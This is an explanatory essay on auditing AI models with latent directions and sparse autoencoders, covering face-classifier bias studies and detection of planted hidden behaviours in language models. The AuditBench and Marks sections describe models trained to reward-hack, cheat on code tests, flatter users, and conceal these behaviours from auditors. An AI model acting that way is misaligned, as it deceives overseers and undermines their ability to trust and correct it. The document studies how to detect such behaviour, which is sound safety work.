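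The J-space covers only some of what a model does. When Anthropic's researchers prevented Claude from using it, the model still conversed normally but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities. Fluent speech, correct grammar and recall of simple facts do not depend on it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, also place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers, so it is not a basis for the whole network. An analyst could use it to look for concepts the model is ready to express, but finding nothing there would not show that the model lacks the information.

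### How much do SAE features tell us?

An SAE can suggest features that nobody thought to look for, whereas the J-space starts from words and the Assistant Axis from a chosen contrast. That advantage is less useful if the features depend on the random seed. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study in which Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on identical data from Llama-3-8B, and only 30% of features appeared in both runs. SAEs with a penalty on feature strength shared more features across runs than TopK SAEs at similar sparsity.

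PC1 explains only part of this instability. Removing PC1 made the most important features far more reproducible, but the share of all features that recurred remained between 44% and 68%. Gerasimov and others found in 2026 that individual features often fail to recur, but the subspaces they span mostly do. They also found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. An SAE may therefore find the right subspace but divide it into somewhat arbitrary features, an ambiguity similar to the one whitening leaves.

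A reproducible direction isn't necessarily a concept, as PC1 shows. Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more useful features either. SAEBench (2025) tests whether SAEs detect known concepts, separate them from one another and have features that an AI model can describe. SAEs with a better balance between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably do better on these tests. Chanin (2026) reported that several benchmark scores are noisy or do not track how well an SAE recovers known true features.

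In Delisle and Tan's own interpretability tests, removing PC1 did not always make the top features easier to describe. One AI model wrote a description of each feature, and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active. Removing PC1 raised the prediction accuracy for Pythia-1.4B's top 100 features from 0.55 to 0.73 (chance is 0.5), but lowered accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

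Simple probes are a more demanding comparison because they can use the whole activation. On the four text-classification tasks, a single SAE feature averaged only 56% to 63% accuracy. With 20 features, accuracy was 5 to 7 percentage points below that of a probe on the full activation, and with 100 it was 1 to 4 points below. The features therefore preserve most of the relevant information, but a label such as "positive review" rarely corresponds to a single feature. Removing PC1 made almost no difference to these results.

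Two studies from 2025 had already raised doubts about the practical value of SAEs. Kantamneni and others tested SAE-based probes in conditions that might favour them, such as scarce or mislabelled data, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. On AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, simple prompting steered models better than SAE features did. Arad and others replied that SAE steering works much better if researchers select features by their effect on the output rather than by the text that activates them.

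Delisle and Tan's steering test also shows how much the choice of features matters. They tried to switch a model's verb between "is" and "are" by editing five SAE features. Each edit also had to pass a control in which changing a noun other than the subject left the verb unchanged. Edits to five features from the original top 50 never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded features aligned with PC1, edits succeeded in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, which had stable top features from the start, the success rate was about 65% either way.

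Editing features worked poorly on a harder task, even with the better selection. The model had to identify which of two people in a sentence was the indirect object, and editing five features changed the answer correctly in 12% of cases for GPT-2 and less than 4% for every other model tested. Features that help control grammatical number may therefore be of little use for tracking who did what to whom.

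He et al. chose features for steering by giving Qwen3 models an example of a refused request and looking for SAE features that were often and strongly active during the refusal. They then used these features to push the models towards refusing both harmful and harmless requests. They report that selected features can cause refusals, but their score counts any response that contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even if the model apologises and then complies.

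## What can an auditor rely on?

An auditor can rely on a latent direction as a lead. It becomes evidence about a named property only after separate tests of its label and its effect. In audits so far, directions in image generators have helped auditors make controlled test images. Directions inside language models have helped only occasionally, and well-designed questions have helped more.

### Searching and testing

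Auditors use latent directions for searches and tests. In a search, the auditor doesn't know what might be wrong with a model and wants a list of possible problems, such as properties of a job application that affect a hiring model's decision. In a test, the auditor starts with a named property, such as skin colour, and checks whether the model encodes it or acts on it.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this distinction explains the mixed record of SAEs. In the studies where SAEs lost to simpler methods, the researchers had specified the concept in advance, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A probe has an advantage there because it can use the whole activation, but it can't list concepts that nobody has thought of. Movva and others used SAEs to look for properties of chatbot responses that predict which response people prefer. They found that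 people often preferred toxic responses, a useful warning for anyone training a model on those preferences.

A search and a test need different evidence because their errors have different consequences. A search can tolerate many false leads if someone checks each one afterwards. Peng and colleagues point out that this check doesn't need the SAE. Given a description such as "headlines about protests", people or another model can label the texts directly and see whether the pattern holds. An unreliable feature then wastes some time but doesn't affect the conclusion. In a test, the reading along the direction is the evidence, so errors in the reading directly affect the result.

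A search also produces chance findings. If an auditor checks 16,000 features for a link to some outcome and none is really linked to it, a 1% significance threshold still gives about 160 apparent links. The auditor therefore needs new data to confirm a hypothesis that came from a search. Labelling the data can't show what a model does with a property, so someone has to change the property and see whether the model's output changes.

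### Audits of face classifiers

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues ran such an experiment on software that classifies faces as male or female (*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, 2020). An earlier audit of commercial systems used photographs of members of national parliaments and found the highest error rates for dark-skinned women. But few of the men in those photographs had long hair, and almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair, so an effect of hair length could look like an effect of skin colour.

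Balakrishnan and colleagues instead used StyleGAN2 to generate faces that differed in chosen ways:

1. They generated 5,000 random faces and paid online workers to rate attributes such as age, skin colour and hair length.
2. They fitted a linear model that predicts each attribute $j$ from the latent vector, with weights $n_j$.
3. They adjusted each $n_j$ to get an editing direction $v_j$ that leaves the predictions for all the other attributes unchanged:

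$$v_j^\top n_k = 0 \quad \text{for all } k \neq j.$$

4. They generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, which combined lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.
5. Workers rated these 8,000 faces too.

Step 3 turns directions for reading into directions for editing. In the skewed code $(p + l,\; l)$ from the first section, the reading directions are $(1, -1)$ for pose and $(0, 1)$ for lighting. Moving along $(1, 0)$, which is perpendicular to the lighting direction, changes only pose. In the face generator, shortening the hair also made the face look more masculine, and the adjustment greatly reduced this effect. But the adjustment covers only the listed attributes, and it depends on the linear models being accurate.

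The ratings in step 5 catch some of the remaining errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues used the ratings as ground truth instead of the intended values, so a face meant to look female counted as male if workers saw a man. They removed unrealistic and ambiguous faces and used a regression to estimate how each attribute affected the classifiers' errors with the other rated attributes held constant. The two rounds took about 520,000 ratings at 1.2 cents each, or roughly $6,000.

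The researchers trained two gender classifiers, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, a dataset meant to be more balanced. On a copy of the parliament photographs, both did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the generated adult faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, while gender, hair length, age, makeup and facial hair all mattered. The first result suggests adding dark-skinned women to the training data, while the second suggests adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

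The finding about skin colour is less certain than it appears from the regression. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed afterwards that changing a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings. A classifier could use earrings to recognise women, which would hide some of its difficulty with dark-skinned women. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them. Lengthening a man's hair often added a beard, but workers had rated facial hair, so the regression could adjust for it. The experiment also tested only two research classifiers, so it doesn't rule out skin-colour bias in the commercial systems from the earlier audit.

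The method can detect differences in accuracy between racial groups when they are large enough. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) applied it to three research models that judge whether two pictures show the same person. The models were less accurate for Black and East Asian groups when checked against people's ratings of how similar the generated faces were in identity.

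In both audits, the directions belong to the generator, not the model under audit. They only have to produce suitable images, and people can inspect every image. An auditor who looks for directions inside the audited model has no such direct check.

### Planted behaviours in language models

Researchers can test an audit against a known answer by training a language model to have a hidden behaviour and asking others to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and others, three of four teams detected a model's hidden objective, reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way its answers are scored. The organisers had also trained the model to conceal it. Four teams are too few to show which tools work best, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Bricken and others later replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

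*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers combined two ways of teaching it (example conversations, or documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

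| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus the model continuing raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus the model writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus answers whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote many varied inputs for the agent. When the agent had to write its own inputs, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

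Five of the tools used the model's activations: SAEs, two kinds of steering, a method that decodes a middle layer as if it were the last, and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe activations in words. On the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

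SAEs did help the agent find one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On one model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE had features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with two of the prompting tools. In this case, the SAE's internal directions were therefore more useful than ordinary chat but less useful than the best prompting tools.

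Some of the SAEs' poor results are due to the agent. One model cheats on programming tests by writing code that fits only the test cases. The SAE returned features for the format of competitive programming problems, and the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and expect it may narrow as agents improve. The SAEs may also have lacked relevant features, because they were trained on the original Llama model, before it learned any of the hidden behaviours.

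Comparing a model with its earlier version may be more effective. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and others in which an agent compared activations from before and after narrow training. The agent identified the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. But an outside auditor may not have the earlier version, and behaviours that emerge from ordinary training may leave less obvious traces.

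The success rates don't measure false alarms. The agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and it could still succeed if nine out of ten of its guesses were wrong. In a real audit, there may be nothing to find, and the auditor has to decide which guesses to report.

### Predicting an error and causing it

A feature can predict a model's mistakes without contributing to them. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues tested this in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), using two small Gemma 3 models that answered multiple-choice questions. Their classifiers used SAE features at the end of the prompt to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, with an average AUROC of 0.715, where 0.5 is chance.

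Many of the features could be responding to the format of the question, so the researchers varied the prompt template and the order of the answers. They scored separately how much each feature depended on the correct answer's letter, the template, the answer order, and properties of the text such as length and topic. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed filters based on these scores and other criteria, and further selection left 55 for the main interventions.

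The researchers changed one feature at a time and measured the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. Changing a selected feature on the words of the question or the answer options moved the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen active features. It corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random features. Changing the selected features corrected 35 answers in total but turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones. The direction of the effect was also not consistent across templates or answer orders. These features influence the model's preferences slightly, but there is no sign that any one of them causes a general type of error. Errors could still depend on many features acting together, which this experiment didn't test.

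The study also shows why a comparison with random features matters. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting false statements. Its features predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, only slightly above the 0.761 for randomly chosen features. The HalluSAE features moved the margin much further than random ones did, but there was no clear evidence that they corrected more answers.

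Nourbakhsh and colleagues report that 95.5% of the HalluSAE features failed their check for format and content effects. This figure also needs a baseline. A feature fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of the four scores, so between 20% and 80% of all tested features must fail in any given setting.

In an audit for bias, the corresponding question is whether a model that encodes a personal attribute also uses it. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, studied two models that grade spoken English tests. For each attribute, such as having Dutch as a first language, they trained a linear classifier on the grader's activations. The classifier's accuracy shows whether the grader encodes the attribute, and its weights give a direction $d$. To measure influence, they compared $d$ with $g_i$, the gradient of the predicted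 score for speaker $i$:

$$B = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(d,\, g_i).$$

A small step along $d$ leaves the score unchanged on average if $B$ is 1, while a step towards the attribute tends to raise the score if $B$ is below 1. Labroo and colleagues found that how accurately an attribute could be detected was not a reliable guide to its influence on the score. Finding the directions with an SAE made attributes easier to detect but weakened their measured link to the score, so an auditor who used only SAE-based directions could underestimate a bias.

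The measure $B$ ignores the length of the gradient, so it doesn't show how many points an attribute is worth. Its chance level also depends on the number of dimensions. A random direction typically has a cosine of up to about 0.04 with the gradient in a layer of 600 dimensions, and up to about 0.22 in a layer of 20. One of the graders has layers of both sizes, and a value of 0.8 would be a clear signal in the larger layer but unremarkable in the smaller one.

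### Tests for a claimed factor

Each of the following tests catches a different error, and a direction can pass several of them and fail the next.

| Test | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Repeat the search with new seeds and new samples | The direction depends on one run or one dataset |
| Compare with random directions or rotations | Almost any direction would give the same result |
| Repeat the analysis on a randomly initialised network | The pattern comes from the input or the architecture, not from training |
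| Predict new examples from the label | The label fits only the examples that suggested it |
| Change the direction and measure side effects | The model doesn't use the direction, or the change affects other properties |
| Compare with a simple supervised method | The direction is a poor measure of the property |

An auditor of one released model can test the search method by repeating the search on that model. The audit doesn't require retraining the model, which tests whether that kind of training reliably produces the factor. Even important features need the repeated search, since 47 of the 50 most important SAE features that Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2 had no match in another run. But a dominant PC1 or a set of smooth waves can recur every time without representing a concept.

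A random direction is a fair comparison for a candidate direction only if the auditor changes the activation by the same amount along both. The random direction should also go through the same processing as the candidate. In Nelson and colleagues' cell-image experiment, for example, whitening with a random rotation produced more than half of the gain from ICA.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with either the encoder's or the decoder's directions fixed at random values, or with limits on how far the decoder's directions could move from their random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. A good score on these benchmarks therefore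 doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own features. The version with limited movement is not completely random, because its directions can turn by up to 37 degrees.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights and 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, especially with larger models, automatically written descriptions predicted where the features were active about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

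Because text already has structure, a random network can produce features that are easy to describe. If every occurrence of "Tuesday" enters the network as the same vector, later layers can keep it distinct from other words without training, and an SAE can find a "Tuesday" feature. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the descriptions' scores fell to near chance. Features in the random networks also tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while features in trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. Their result shows that a feature with a good description may reflect the text alone, though Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

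An auditor should settle the wording of a feature's label, then use it to predict how active the feature will be on new examples. These should include near misses, such as honest accounts of fraud for a feature labelled "deception". How far an auditor can trust an active feature also depends on how common the property is. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of deceptive texts and 10% of honest ones, and 1% of all texts are deceptive. In 1,000 texts, it will be active on 9 deceptive ones and 99 honest ones, so only about 8% of the texts it flags are deceptive. A test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest texts would hide this problem, because 90% of the flagged texts would be deceptive.

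Before making any change, the auditor should list the properties that ought to stay the same. After the change, the auditor should measure those properties along with the intended effect. The list can be incomplete, as with the earrings, so someone should also look through the changed outputs for unexpected side effects.

A probe trained on the full activation is a natural baseline for a direction proposed to represent a named property. If the probe detects the property reliably and the direction doesn't, the auditor should use the probe. A classifier that uses only the input text, such as one based on word counts, is also worth trying. If it does just as well, the model's activations may contain nothing about the property beyond what is obvious in the text.

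### From a label to a sentence in a report

Suppose an auditor examines a grader that scores transcripts of spoken answers from 0 to 6, like the text-based one Labroo and colleagues studied. An unsupervised search returns a direction, and most of the speakers with the highest readings along it are Dutch. The proposed claim is that the grader has a direction for Dutch speakers and favours them.

There is an obvious alternative explanation. In Labroo and colleagues' training data, the 135 Dutch speakers had an average score of 4.46 from human examiners, and all the other speakers averaged 3.64. A direction for general ability would also place many Dutch speakers near the top. The auditor takes the following steps, whose results are invented for illustration:

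1. **Repeat the search.** Nine of ten runs, with different seeds and different halves of the data, return nearly the same direction. It is not an accident of one run.
2. **Test the label.** On new speakers, the reading separates Dutch speakers from others with 80% accuracy, where chance is 50%. When the auditor compares only speakers with the same examiner's score, accuracy falls to 70%. Ability explained part of the pattern.
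3. **Try simpler explanations.** A classifier that counts words also reaches 70%, mainly by using place names such as "Amsterdam". So does a probe on a copy of the grader with random weights. The test asks candidates about their background, so many of them mention where they live. With place names removed, the accuracy of the original direction falls to 52%. A better label is "mentions places in the Netherlands".
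4. **Change the activation.** Raising the reading by the usual difference between the groups adds 0.12 points to the score. Of 1,000 random steps of the same length, 95% change it by less than 0.05. However, the step also raises a separate reading for range of vocabulary, so place names may not explain the whole effect.
5. **Change the input.** In 200 new transcripts, the auditor replaces Dutch place names with Thai ones and leaves everything else alone. The average score falls by 0.10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.14. Replacing one Dutch place name with another changes it by less than 0.01.

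The auditor can now write, "In 200 transcripts, replacing Dutch place names with Thai ones lowered the average score from this version of the grader by 0.10 points on a 0-to-6 scale (95% interval: 0.06 to 0.14)."

This sentence doesn't mention the direction, although the auditor might never have thought of place names without it. It also isn't a claim that the grader favours Dutch speakers overall. The effect is much smaller than the 0.82-point gap in the examiners' scores, which could reflect a real difference in ability.

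The auditor would need another experiment to show that the grader uses this particular direction. They could swap the place names again while holding the reading along the direction constant. If the score no longer changed, that would be good evidence that the effect passes through the direction. If it still fell by 0.10 points, the names would have to be affecting the score in some other way.

### When a search finds nothing

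An auditor who finds no direction for a property cannot conclude that the model lacks it. SAEs are especially likely to miss rare features, and a dangerous behaviour that appears only in unusual situations might well depend on one. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real models. Each SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

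The inputs may also fail to trigger the property. The SAE tool in AuditBench used activations from 50 general prompts. If only one prompt in 10,000 activates a feature, a random sample of 50 has a 0.5% chance of including such a prompt. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and none of the tools that used activations helped the agent find it. When the agent had the models write users' messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

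Even with suitable inputs, the model may represent the property along a curve or spread it over many directions. A method that ranks directions by variance may also place the property too low in the ranking for anyone to examine it.

A negative result means more if the auditor knows how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. The auditor can estimate this by planting similar properties in copies of the model and running the same search on them. The estimate depends heavily on how the auditor plants the properties. In AuditBench, average success across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest.

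Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some hidden behaviour, and uses a search that never raises false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to about 5% with the higher success rate and 8% with the lower one, neither of which is close to zero. A reading that works today may also fail after further training, because training can change how the model represents the property.

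A careful auditor describes the search along with its result. For example, the auditor might report examining 5,000 prompts from customer conversations and finding no direction for the behaviour, and add that the same search found 6 of 20 planted examples. Readers can then see that the search would probably have missed the behaviour if it were there.
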